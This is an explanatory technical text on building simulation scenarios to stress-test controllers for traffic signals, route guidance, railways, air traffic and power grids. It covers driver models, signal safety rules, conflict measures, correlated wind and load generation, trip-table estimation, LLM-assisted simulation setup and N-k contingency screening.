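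Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The following driver wants a gap of 2 + 24 + 34 = 60 metres, where the 34 comes from the closing speed. That is twice the actual gap, so the acceleration is about 0.73 × (1 − 0.04 − 4) = −2.2 m/s². One second later, the following car has slowed to 12.8 m/s and the gap is 26 metres, and the formula gives gentler braking of 0.9 m/s².

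These simulated drivers do not crash. When comfortable braking is not enough to avoid an obstacle, the formula makes the car brake harder than the minimum required, which brings it back under control. The drivers also react instantly and never look away from the road.

Treiber and colleagues tested the model against traffic jams on German motorways. They simulated sections up to 13 km long using only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends, and changed only $T$ to represent different bottlenecks. The model reproduced the general patterns, including stop-and-go waves, which travel backwards at about 15 km/h. All the simulated drivers were identical and none changed lanes. According to the paper, a closer numerical match would need different types of driver. These results are good evidence that the model gets jams roughly right, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate in the seconds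 before a crash, which the study did not examine.

SUMO's default rule comes from the physicist Stefan Krauß, and so does the one in CityFlow, a faster simulator that Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *CityFlow*, built for training signal controllers. Their version lets a car go as fast as it can while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The highest safe speed $u$ for the next step solves

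$$\frac{v_F + u}{2}\,\Delta t + \frac{u^2}{2d_F} = s + \frac{v_L^2}{2d_L}$$

The left side is the distance the follower covers during the step plus its braking distance, and the right side is the gap plus the leader's braking distance. The follower's and leader's speeds are $v_F$ and $v_L$, and their maximum braking rates are $d_F$ and $d_L$.

If both cars in the example can brake at 4.5 m/s², this limit is 15.3 metres per second, so the follower would not have to slow down yet. CityFlow applies other limits, including one on the time gap, that may slow the car earlier. Two rules that both prevent crashes can differ on whether a driver brakes at all, so a tester will count different numbers of near misses under each.

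### What a signal controller sees and sets

SUMO-RL is an open-source package that connects SUMO to reinforcement learning. According to SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal*, a controller by default observes which green phase is active, whether the minimum green time has passed, how full each incoming lane is, and how much of each lane a queue occupies. A car counts as queued when it is moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. For the junction in Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment*, which has four phases and eight incoming lanes, the observation contains 4 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 21 numbers. None represents a waiting pedestrian or the speed of an approaching car. The controller's only action is to choose which phase will be green for the next five seconds.

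CityFlow gives a controller similar information: the number of vehicles in each lane, the number waiting, and their speeds. The 2019 version let an outside program set the signals and add vehicles, but not change how existing vehicles behaved. Its main attraction is speed. On a grid of 30 by 30 junctions with tens of thousands of vehicles, SUMO ran about three steps per second, while CityFlow ran 72 using eight processor threads. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025), a survey, still lists it as a test environment.

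Zhang and colleagues checked CityFlow's accuracy by comparing its average travel times with SUMO's. The times differed by 0.07% at 100 vehicles an hour and by 1.06% at 500. The gap widened as traffic grew, and even 500 vehicles an hour is light traffic. SUMO is also a simulator, so the comparison would not reveal any errors the two share.

### Which safety rules are built in

Real traffic signals follow a few rules whatever program controls them. A green light lasts for a minimum time so that an immediate change doesn't surprise drivers. Yellow gives approaching drivers time to stop, and a short all-red period lets the junction clear. Traffic streams whose paths cross never have an unconditional green at the same time. A simulator may enforce these rules, leave them to the controller or omit them, so a tester has to check how it handles each rule.

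SUMO's automatically generated signal plans put a yellow after every green and base its length on the speed of the incoming roads. They include no all-red period unless the user asks for one. Left-turning cars may have a green at the same time as oncoming traffic, as on many real roads, and must then yield under right-of-way rules.

SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment* gives defaults of five seconds for the minimum green and two seconds for the yellow. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds, but a driver who takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. A driver between 28 and 46 metres from the line when the light turns yellow can therefore neither stop in time nor reach the line before red. Without an all-red period, the cross traffic gets its green as soon as the light turns red. SUMO's *Safety* warns that a yellow too short for the traffic's speed causes emergency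 braking and possibly rear-end crashes, so testers should check the log for emergency braking as well as delays.

SUMO-RL also has a maximum green time of 60 seconds, but doesn't enforce it by default. Without enforcement, a learned controller could keep the main road green throughout the rush hour. If three cars in a side street waited half an hour each, the average delay across 2,000 cars would rise by only 2.7 seconds. Testers would hardly notice this from the average alone, so they should also report the longest wait.

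Published experiments vary in how much they let the controller decide. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the controller could only set the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds, while the order of the phases was fixed and yellow lasted three seconds. The controller in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) chose freely among eight phases without conflicting movements, with a total of five seconds of yellow and all-red at each change. The sample plans for American-style controllers in SUMO's *Traffic Lights with NEMA Phases* also allow five seconds for yellow and all-red combined. Controllers with these restrictions cannot choose conflicting greens, so the experiments can reveal long queues and neglected side streets but not whether the controllers would follow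 the rules without the restrictions.

An outside program can also bypass the stored phases and set every light at a junction directly, using the commands in SUMO's *Change Traffic Lights State*. Jakob (2018), a SUMO developer, explained on the project's mailing list that such a program has to time the phases itself. It could also give crossing streams a green light at the same time. SUMO always detects the resulting crashes beyond the junction, but it records those inside the junction only if the user turns on an option. With the option off, simulated cars may pass through each other, and a dangerous controller can appear to reduce delays.

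If a controller can set traffic lights directly, its test should include the cabinet monitor that would intervene on a real street, or at least count every conflicting green signal as a failure.

### When advice changes the traffic

Drivers, unlike electric current, respond to forecasts. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) explain in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* that a driver has to judge each route by the congestion that everyone's choices create. Traffic is in *user equilibrium* when no driver could arrive sooner by changing route while the others kept theirs. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that this is not always the best outcome for drivers as a group.

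In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. A driver who goes from Start to A, over the link to B and on to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do this, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80, which is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

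A navigation system that directed every driver could reduce the average travel time. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics laboratory at Heidelberg University, notes that the best possible average is slightly below 65 minutes. It works out to 64.7 minutes if the system sends 500 drivers over the link and splits the rest between the old routes. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so most drivers would have a reason to ignore the advice.

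A competing navigation service could use this to attract customers. If it sent another 500 drivers over the link, half from each of the two old routes, the average would return to 65 minutes, erasing the first system's gain. The link would still be 20 minutes faster than the alternatives, so more drivers would switch. A simulation with only one navigation service would not reproduce this.

The share of drivers who follow a system's advice matters even without a competitor. Suppose the link is closed, and 3,000 drivers plan to go through A and 1,000 through B. The trips would take 75 and 55 minutes, so a system advises those heading for A to switch. If a third of them comply, both routes take 65 minutes. If two thirds comply, the imbalance is reversed. If all of them comply, the trip through B takes 85 minutes, 10 minutes longer than the trip they were advised to avoid.

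Delayed information makes such overshooting more likely. A system using ten-minute-old measurements keeps recommending a road after it has filled, then sends drivers away from it after it has started to clear. Tests of route-advice systems therefore have to vary the share of drivers who comply, the age of the data and the number of services giving advice. The simulator also has to let the advice change the traffic during the run. If it replays fixed routes, the system's predictions will look better than they would on real roads.

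Signal timing also changes which routes drivers take, but more slowly. If a controller gives one street more green time, drivers will switch to it from other streets over the following days. A test with fixed routes leaves this out, even if the original estimate of who travels where was perfect.

### Measuring danger without crashes

Counting crashes is not enough to estimate crash rates when the simulated drivers are designed not to crash. In SUMO, the count is mostly useful for finding faults in the model. By default, SUMO records a "collision" whenever the gap between a car and the one ahead falls below the rear car's minimum, normally 2.5 metres, and then moves the rear car to the next road on its route. Jakob (2021) adds that recorded crashes at junctions can come from errors in the road map or bugs in the software.

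Testers therefore count *conflicts*, encounters in which two vehicles came close to crashing. SUMO's *SSM Device* defines the usual measures, with these default thresholds:

| Measure | Calculation | Counts as a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | For a car following another: gap divided by closing speed | Below 3 seconds |
| Deceleration to avoid a crash | For a car following another: closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap | Above 3 m/s² |
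| Post-encroachment time | Time between one vehicle leaving a crossing point and the next reaching it | Below 2 seconds |

In the car-following example above, the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second. The time to collision is therefore 6 seconds and the necessary deceleration is 0.42 m/s², so the encounter is not a conflict by either measure. At a gap of 10 metres, the time to collision would be 2 seconds and the necessary deceleration 1.25 m/s². The encounter would then be a conflict by time to collision, because the driver would have little time to react, but not by deceleration, because the driver would not have to brake hard.

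Each measure also misses some dangerous situations. Time to collision is undefined when both cars have the same speed, even if they are one metre apart at 120 km/h. Post-encroachment time records when vehicles passed instead of predicting it, but it does not apply to cars following one another. SUMO's version covers only vehicles, ignores sideways conflicts between neighbouring lanes and treats all crossing lanes as if they met at right angles. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists pedestrian and U-turn crashes among the types its own simulation measures do not represent.

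The choice of software can also change the number of conflicts counted. In *Questions about SSM device*, a post on SUMO's mailing list, a user reported 600 conflicts from the FHWA's analysis program and 800 from SUMO, with the same thresholds. Though only one user's experience, this is a good reason to use the same program throughout a comparison.

Conflicts are far more common than crashes on real roads, and de Gelder et al. (2023) cite research in which the frequency of conflicts predicts the frequency of crashes. Simulated conflicts predict crashes less well. In 2008 the FHWA compared them with crash records at 83 junctions with signals and found that they explained only about 40% of the variation in crashes. One likely reason is that many real crashes begin with a driver's mistake, such as looking away or running a red light, and standard simulated drivers don't make such mistakes.

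SUMO users can make simulated drivers enter a junction after the light turns red, ignore other vehicles with a chosen probability, or misjudge another car's braking. The simulation then produces crashes, but their number depends directly on the probabilities the user chose. Unless those probabilities come from observations of real drivers, the results can be used to compare two controllers but not to predict how many people either would injure. Even the comparison can be wrong if one controller provokes more mistakes, for instance by keeping drivers waiting so long that they run the light.

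### Rail and air traffic

Flatland, which Mussi, Losapio and colleagues describe in their position paper, is an open-source railway simulator developed by Swiss and German rail operators and AI researchers. It represents the tracks as a grid of cells, and the track layout limits which neighbouring cells a train can enter. At each step every train takes one action, such as going forward, turning or stopping. With five choices per train, ten trains have almost ten million joint actions. Random malfunctions stop trains for several steps, and the user sets how often they happen and how long they last.

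Trains in Flatland can't occupy the same cell, much as signalling equipment on a real railway keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher decides. The danger for a dispatching controller is therefore a delay that spreads from train to train. Suppose trains are due every 12 minutes on a stretch of track that each one occupies for 10 minutes. If a fault holds the first train for 10 minutes, the next four run 8, 6, 4 and 2 minutes late, which makes 30 minutes of delay across five trains. With a train every 11 minutes, the same fault causes 55 minutes of delay across ten trains.

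Busier timetables have less slack to absorb a fault, which matters for the Swiss railways because they plan to increase capacity by 30% by 2040. Delays also spread from line to line, because a late train may block a junction or hold up a connection. Mussi and colleagues point out that a local rescheduling decision can affect traffic across a whole network long after it is made. In the worst case, two trains meet head-on on a single track, neither can proceed, and the trains behind them stop too. This deadlock lasts until someone moves a train back, whereas a queue of cars usually clears once demand falls. Simulations need long enough episodes and large enough networks for such effects to appear.

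The position paper describes BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator that Delft University of Technology began developing in 2013. It models how different types of aircraft climb, turn and accelerate, and includes a worldwide database of airports and navigation points. It can also use performance data for 295 aircraft types from a separate database. Researchers can replace individual parts, such as the autopilot or the program that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft, to test a controller on one task while the rest of the simulation stays the same.

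Aircraft cannot stop and wait as trains and cars can, so controllers have to keep them apart while they move, typically by 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each, at the same height and 60 nautical miles apart, will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in 3 minutes and 40 seconds and meet 20 seconds later. A test can count each loss of separation as a failure without waiting for a collision, which makes safety easier to measure than on the road. Onboard systems that prevent collisions at the last moment are a separate safeguard with their own stress tests.

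A controller can also keep every pair of aircraft apart and still create an unsafe situation. Mussi and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and capacity, because putting more aircraft in a sector, or spacing them more closely, can overload the people who manage it. A simulation that tracks only aircraft positions would not measure this workload, so the extra flights would appear to be a gain.

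## Generating ordinary operating conditions

Even without a fault, a grid scenario needs a value for every point of consumption and every power station at every time step. With 100 points of consumption and 50 power stations, a week of five-minute steps requires 302,400 values. Operators rarely publish records that detailed, so engineers generate most of the values. If the generated conditions are too calm, a controller can pass the test without doing much. If they include combinations of values that never occur in practice, the controller may fail for reasons that would not arise on a real grid.

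### Chronix2Grid, step by step

Many scenarios for Grid2Op come from Chronix2Grid, an open-source program from RTE. It generates consumption first, then wind and solar production, then an estimate of line losses, and finally the output of all other power stations. Chronix2Grid's *Getting Started* lists separate random seeds for consumption, renewables and dispatch, so a tester can generate new wind and solar production while keeping consumption the same.

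Chronix2Grid's *Description of implemented models* gives the formulas. The consumption of a site is

$$\text{load}_t = P_{\max}\, w_t\,(s_t + \sigma f_t)$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the site's maximum, $w_t$ a weekly profile that includes the daily rhythm, and $s_t$ a seasonal curve that falls from 1 in early December to 4/7 in June. The last term is random noise that stands for temperature. If a site has a maximum of 100 MW and the weekly profile is at 0.8, it consumes 80 MW in December and 46 MW in June, before noise. The seasonal curve has only one peak, so these scenarios have no second peak in summer from air conditioning.

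The noise has to be similar at neighbouring sites and at neighbouring times. Chronix2Grid lays a coarse mesh over the map, draws an independent random number at each node, and interpolates to the location of each site. It repeats this at coarse time intervals and joins the results with a smooth curve. Nearby sites share nodes and so get similar noise, while distant sites get unrelated noise.

Solar production is a fixed yearly pattern multiplied by noise that, in the documentation's example, changes about every 20 minutes. Wind production has three noise terms, with time scales of five hours, one day and two weeks, inside an exponential function that amplifies their effect. With the example settings, a wind farm in early December produces 28% of its capacity when all the noise is zero, 67% when the two slower terms both equal +1, and 10% when both equal −1.

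These scenarios add random noise to temperature and wind independently, so within a given season a cold evening is no more likely to be calm than a mild one. Some of the hardest days for grids in northern Europe are both cold and windless, so a tester who wants such days at a realistic rate has to add them.

The other power stations must cover consumption plus estimated losses, minus wind and solar output. Chronix2Grid looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps each station within its output and ramp rate limits and keeps hydroelectric production within seasonal bounds. If it finds no schedule, the user can turn off some or all of the ramp limits. This option is for debugging, and the resulting scenario may contain power stations whose output changes faster than any real station's could. The listed constraints do not include line limits, so the schedule may overload lines, which the controller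 under test must then relieve. A real control room would usually start from a schedule that someone had already checked against the network.

Losses depend on the flows, which Chronix2Grid can't calculate until it has a schedule. An optional last step runs the schedule through Grid2Op with a controller that does nothing, calculates the losses, and assigns the difference to one chosen power station. This can push that station past its limits, in which case the program either stops or prints a warning, depending on a setting.

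The user can then compare the result with reference data. Chronix2Grid's *KPI* describes charts of consumption by weekday, the number of cloudy days, the correlations between wind farms, and the share of solar energy produced at night. The French reference data cover three regions with different climates. Some of the data are RTE's production records, but others come from Renewables.ninja, a website that models wind and solar output, so part of the comparison is between two models. The charts have no pass mark, and because most of them describe typical behaviour, a scenario set could match them all and still have too few windless weeks.

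Generated operating conditions can also differ from those of the present grid. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes how the organisers of the 2022 Grid2Op competition favoured renewable generators and penalised fossil fuels to represent a future energy mix.

Chronix2Grid can also produce wind and solar series with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates series from random numbers, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The networks supplied with Chronix2Grid come from a research paper without further tuning, and they generate only one value every two hours. A simulation with five-minute steps needs 24 values in that time, so any ramp shorter than two hours is missing.

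They also generate two days at a time, with no seasons and no link between batches. If one batch in ten is calm, four calm batches in a row, or eight calm days, would come up once in 10,000 attempts. Real weather is far more persistent. Nachtrieb, Fiddaman and colleagues note in *Know Noise* that fluctuations in wind and solar power can stay correlated for more than a month. A controller that manages batteries or reservoirs would hardly ever face a long shortage in these scenarios.

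### Why correlation matters

Take ten wind farms that each produce 40 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 20 MW. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of their total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = 20\sqrt{10\,(1 + 9\rho)}\ \text{MW}$$

The average total is 400 MW for any $\rho$. Suppose the grid has enough reserve to cope as long as the farms together produce at least 200 MW. If the farms vary independently and their total is normally distributed, the standard deviation is 63 MW and the total is below 200 MW for about 7 hours a year. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 148 MW and the total is below 200 MW for about 780 hours a year. Each farm's output has the same distribution in both cases, so a tester who checked the farms one at a time would not notice the difference.

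Consumption works the same way. Chatzos, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Data-Driven Time Series Reconstruction for Modern Power Systems Research*, point out that when researchers sample each load independently, the random variations cancel and the total barely changes. On real transmission grids, total load can vary by more than 30% within a day.

A common alternative is to divide the national total in fixed shares and add a little noise. Chatzos and colleagues tried this on France's twelve regions, with shares from a single snapshot of the grid and 5% noise. When they plotted the results against the historical data, the two sets of points did not overlap. Shares estimated from the previous year's data worked better, but the overlap was still partial, especially in winter. Their own method divides each published regional total among the region's sites, using random weights that are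 more similar for sites close together.

Negative as well as positive correlation between wind farms can strain a grid. On the January day that Chatzos and colleagues examined, wind production in Provence was negatively correlated with production in the north-east of France. These opposite swings steady the national total but increase the flow on the lines between the two areas. Scenarios that treat wind farms as independent would understate that flow. They also overstate how much some farms can make up for low output at others during a regional calm.

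### Ways to generate correlated series

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Past days or weeks | The same days in a new order | Events that the record lacks; jumps where two blocks meet |
| Copula | The range of values at each site and a table of correlations | New values with the right ranges and average correlations | Extremes that strike many sites at once |
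| GAN | Long records | Series that look real one at a time | Correlations between sites; steep ramps |
| Diffusion model | Long records | Whole sets of series, made by removing noise step by step | Combinations that break the laws of the grid |

Resampling keeps every correlation in the record, because each day really happened. But reweighting recorded events adds no new ones, as Brenner and Amin (2026) point out in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*. They compared reweighting with learned models in planning new capacity for a 20-zone power network. Plans based on a learned model cost less under changed conditions when the record was short and the model had captured the right structure. The advantage shrank as the record grew or when conditions changed in ways the model had not learned. A generator is therefore most useful when the record is short, which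 is also when its output is hardest to check.

A copula separates how each site behaves from how the sites move together. In the usual version, the user converts each site's values to a bell curve, estimates the correlations, draws new values from a joint bell curve and converts them back. Ludkovski, Swindle and Grannan (2022) use such a method to generate hourly scenarios for more than 500 solar and wind farms on a grid like that of Texas. Because 500 farms form 124,750 pairs, far too many to estimate reliably one by one from a few years of daily data, they group similar farms into clusters. In a joint bell curve, the sites become closer to independent as their values become more extreme. This matters for safety because a real storm can shut down every turbine in a region.

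GANs don't need this assumption, but they have no built-in way to represent what the sites have in common. In *Wind Power Scenario Generation based on the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, Cho, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on five-minute data from twenty Australian wind farms. The generated series had realistic shapes, but neighbouring farms peaked at the same moment, when in reality one follows the other. Correlations across all twenty farms matched the real ones poorly, and the GAN underestimated how much output changes from step to step. When the researchers tried to generate a period of extreme ramps, the result still resembled output in ordinary weather.

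Cho and colleagues got better results by combining the GAN with a statistical model that separates shared weather from local variation. The average output was then within 5% of the real average. The largest remaining mismatch was in fluctuations lasting one to seven days, which determine the length of calm spells.

The amount of training data can greatly affect what a model can generate. In *Generation of Synthetic Multi-Resolution Time Series Load Data*, Pinceti, Sankar and Kosut (2021) trained a GAN on more than 70 terabytes of grid measurements. It generates consumption series lasting from seconds to years, at up to 30 samples per second. Few other research groups could obtain such measurements, but anyone can use the trained model.

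*Diff2SP* (2026) tests a diffusion model by training it on artificial data with known correlations, so that errors in the correlations it generates can be measured directly. This isn't possible with real data, because the true correlations are unknown.

Load series with perfect statistics may still be impossible on a given network, because the AC equations can have no solution for all the loads together even when each is plausible by itself. *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a diffusion model that generates networks and loads together. Training rewards the model when the power flow has a solution, and also when voltages, line flows and generators stay within their limits. Both rewards make sense for planning studies, but the second is a problem for safety tests, because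 overloaded but solvable states are the most important ones to test a controller on. A tester would want to keep the first reward and drop or reverse the second.

### A dataset for continental Europe

*A large synthetic dataset for machine learning applications in power transmission grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and Jacquod, 2024) generates 20 years of hourly production and consumption for the open European grid model described earlier. It starts from the hourly consumption that ENTSO-E publishes for 25 countries and divides it among 4,097 points according to the population nearby.

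With fixed shares, the values for all towns in a country would rise and fall exactly together. Adding random noise to each hour would break that link but also blur the daily and weekly rhythms. Gillioz and colleagues therefore split the national series into waves of different frequencies, varied the waves at random in a way that preserves the rhythms, and recombined them separately for each point. An adjustable setting controls the correlation between points in the same country, which they set to about 0.8.

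Output for nuclear plants comes from historical data. An optimisation program schedules the other plants a full year at a time, with each plant's annual production fixed in advance. Most such programs minimise cost and treat line limits as hard boundaries, which tends to leave several lines at exactly 100% of their limit. This one adds a penalty that grows with the load on each line. It also varies the plants' costs at random, because otherwise hydroelectric plants would run far more smoothly than real ones do.

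The validation used several kinds of real data:

- For consumption, they compared the correlations between pairs of points with confidential data on the 163 nodes of the Swiss grid.
- For individual power stations, they compared the generated output with ENTSO-E's records of selected plants.
- For whole countries, they compared production by type, such as fossil fuels in Germany and hydroelectricity in Switzerland.

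All of these agreed well, but the Swiss comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the correlation was an adjustable setting, and the same value was used for every other country for lack of data.

The dataset also has limits for testing controllers. Its power stations are those of 2016, with far too little wind and solar. The flows are calculated with the DC approximation, which leaves out voltages, and the hourly steps miss anything faster. Because the schedule avoids heavily loaded lines, the grid is under little strain in most hours. A safety test would need states closer to the N-1 limit, and Gillioz and colleagues note that users can adjust the method to produce them.

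### Loads that history does not contain

Methods that learn from old records cannot simulate a kind of customer that did not exist when the records were made. AI data centres are the most urgent case, since a single one can draw as much power as a city. Their consumption depends on computing jobs, which can start and stop within seconds.

*OpenG2G* (Chung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates data centres connected to a grid. It replays the measured power use of servers running language models, along with the number of words they produce and how long users wait. A controller can change the *batch size*, the number of requests a server handles at once. Larger batches use more power and produce more text. In one simulated hour on a small local grid, a training job on 2,400 processors adds up to 0.96 MW and lowers the voltage below 95% of its nominal value until the job ends.

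Chung and colleagues generated random scenarios that varied in solar output, other consumption, training jobs and changes in the number of servers, and used them to compare three controllers. A simple rule reacted to the worst voltage, a learned policy adjusted the batch sizes by trial and error, and an optimisation method called OFO used a fitted model of the servers and the grid. OFO kept the voltages closest to their limits on all three test grids.

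The choice of scenarios favoured OFO, though. To exclude impossible cases, the test set included only scenarios in which OFO could remove at least 70% of the voltage violation. This also excluded any scenario that OFO handled badly and another controller might have handled well. In the final test OFO removed between 82% and 95% of the violation on average, but because of this filter the average could not have fallen below 70%. A fairer filter would keep every scenario that at least one controller can handle. A safety test should also include some scenarios that no controller can handle, to measure how much damage each controller does.

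The replayed measurements are also limited to what servers consume when the power supply is normal. A real data centre may switch to its own backup power when the voltage dips, and the sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid more than the original dip.

Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue in *CityLearn v3* that realistic scenarios for local energy communities have to include the time by which each electric car must be charged. If a controller postpones charging at 18:00, the car needs the same energy later, perhaps at 23:00, when everyone else's cars are charging too. A consumption series fixed in advance leaves out this rebound, so postponing appears to add nothing to later demand. They also show that averaging over longer steps can hide short peaks without changing the annual energy. For example, a charger that draws 12 kW for a quarter of an hour appears as 3 kW in hourly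 data.

### Who travels where

The road equivalent of a consumption series is a *trip table*, which gives the number of trips from each zone of a city to every other zone. A table for a city with 100 zones has 9,900 entries. The city may have only a few hundred detectors, which count passing cars but don't record where they come from or where they are going.

Engineers usually start from an old table, based on a household survey or on phone data, and adjust it until the simulated traffic matches the counts. A standard way is to choose the trips $x_k$ for each pair $k$ that minimise

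$$\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_k^0)^2}{u_k} + \sum_a \frac{\left(\sum_k p_{ak}\,x_k - c_a\right)^2}{w_a}$$

Here $x_k^0$ is the old estimate, $c_a$ the count at detector $a$, and $p_{ak}$ the share of pair $k$'s trips that pass that detector. The constants $u_k$ and $w_a$ reflect how much error to expect in the old table and in the counts. The shares $p_{ak}$ depend on which routes drivers choose. Those choices depend on congestion, which in turn depends on the trips being estimated. The program therefore alternates between estimating trips and simulating routes until neither changes much.

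To measure the fit, traffic engineers often use the GEH statistic, which compares a simulated hourly flow $M$ with a counted flow $C$:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

Under British guidance, the GEH statistic, which compares simulated and observed hourly traffic counts, should be below 5 at 85% or more of the detectors. If the simulated count is 50 cars an hour too high, the statistic is 2.2 on a road that carries 500 cars an hour, which passes, and 5.8 on a road that carries 50, which fails.

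A table of trips between origins and destinations can match every traffic count and still be wrong. Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive from A and 400 from B. They all cross one bridge, and then 500 drive to C and 500 to D. The number driving from A to C could be anything from 100 to 500, with the other three pairs adjusted to match. That gives 401 possible tables, all of which match the counts exactly, with a GEH of zero at every detector. Now suppose a controller can send drivers from A to C over another road when the bridge is full. It could remove 100 cars an hour from the bridge under one table and 500 under another, so testers can't tell from the counts whether its advice would clear the queue. They can repeat the test with several tables that fit the counts.

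Counts taken during a traffic jam also understate demand. If 1,500 drivers an hour want to cross a bridge that can carry 1,200, the detector on the bridge counts only 1,200. A table fitted to that count leaves out 300 drivers an hour, so the jam may never form in the simulation.

### Language models as scenario writers

Setting up a simulation means choosing a network, connecting several programs and entering many settings. Language models can now do much of this from a written description. *AutoB2G* (Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues, 2026) does this for studies of how buildings affect a local grid. One agent selects the modules a simulation needs from a library that records their dependencies. Other agents write the code, run it and fix any errors they find.

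They scored the results against a checklist for each task, covering the required functions, settings and outputs. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Model | Simple task, single attempt | Simple task, AutoB2G | Complex task, single attempt | Complex task, AutoB2G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.80 | 9.87 | 6.44 | 9.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.80 | 9.47 | 5.11 | 7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.60 | 9.47 | 6.22 | 9.11 |

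The library and the repairs matter most for complex tasks. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A score of 9 means that the set-up met 90% of the checklist on average, not that 90% of set-ups succeeded, and one wrong setting can invalidate a safety test.

Two conventional power-flow programs, pandapower and OpenDSS, provide the physical check. They can detect a network that has no solution, but not a wrong input that produces a plausible solution. If a request for a 5 MW load ends up in the settings as 5 kW, the power flow solves easily, every output is present, and the grid looks safer than it is.

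In AutoB2G, another language-model agent looks for such mistakes by comparing the settings and outputs with the request. Its developers report that it can miss subtle inconsistencies in the settings or the order of steps, and the automatic repair then fails too. The agents may also add components nobody asked for when a description is ambiguous. A person can inspect the diagnosis and give corrections, but only if someone notices the problem. Ordinary code can do some of this checking more reliably, for example by comparing total consumption with the request and each line's limit with the original network data, before anyone counts the run as evidence.

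## Generating faults, attacks and bad measurements

A scenario also needs faults, and the simplest source is a list of contingencies that a tester works through one at a time. The list grows quickly when it includes combinations of losses, called N-k contingencies, where k is the number of components lost. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. According to *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024), operators typically check the loss of each component on its own and add a few larger combinations chosen by rules of thumb.

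### Shortening the list

*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives run times for a 39-point test grid. Checking each loss on its own takes 0.14 seconds, checking every combination of three takes 33 seconds, and checking every combination of six takes more than three hours. These times all work out to about 3.6 milliseconds per combination. At that speed, checking every pair in the 1,000-component grid would take half an hour, and checking every triple would take almost a week. The actual times would be longer because each power flow takes longer on a larger grid.

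Screening methods replace most of these power flows with cheaper calculations. Many use *line outage distribution factors*, which give the share of a lost line's flow that moves to each remaining line. If $f_e$ is the flow on the lost line $e$, the new flow on line $\ell$ is approximately

$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e$$

If the direct line fails in the triangle from the section on grid simulation, all of its flow moves to the detour. The factor is therefore 1, and the formula gives 30 + 1 × 60 = 90 MW with one multiplication and one addition.

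*Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013) describes a method that certified 99.9% of double losses as safe on a model of the Polish grid with about 3,000 nodes. At that rate, only about 500 of 499,500 pairs would still need checking. Such a certificate depends on the flow model used, and if that is the DC approximation, as is common, it doesn't cover voltage problems.

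A list of dangerous combinations that engineers prepare in advance can also go out of date within hours. Mai and colleagues point out that losing the same two components may be harmless under light load but cause overloads under heavy load. They train a diffusion model to generate dangerous combinations for the grid's current state, then check each one with a full power flow calculation. If at least 5% of the generated combinations are severe, the chance of finding no severe case among $B$ of them is at most $0.95^B$, so checking 90 gives at least a 99% chance of finding one.

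This guarantee is limited because it covers finding one severe case, not all of them. It also assumes that the 5% figure, which comes from tests on earlier states, holds for the present one. The severity score adds the largest change in any line's flow to the largest voltage deviation, so a large shift of power onto a line counts as severe even if the line was nearly empty.

Testing a learned controller requires simulating a whole episode for each contingency, because the controller may rescue the grid or make things worse. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a test that covers every combination of a given number of line losses and averages the controller's survival time, its reward and the number of cascading failures. Testers should also list the individual failures, because averages can hide the worst ones. If 500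 of 499,500 pairs of line losses cause an immediate blackout, average survival time falls by only 0.1%.

### Faults that strike together

Another approach draws faults at random during the episode, usually giving each line an independent chance of failing. Real lines do not fail independently. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates from a utility's records that, if they did, at most 0.2% of initial outages would involve several lines at about the same time, but the share in the records is far higher. Giving every line the same chance is also a mistake, because some lines fail much more often than others.

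Weather is one reason faults coincide. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) examines groups of lines that failed within the same minute, using 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-western United States and 12 years from New York's grid operator. Lightning can cause several faults in one area almost at once, because a single strike may reach the ground at several points.

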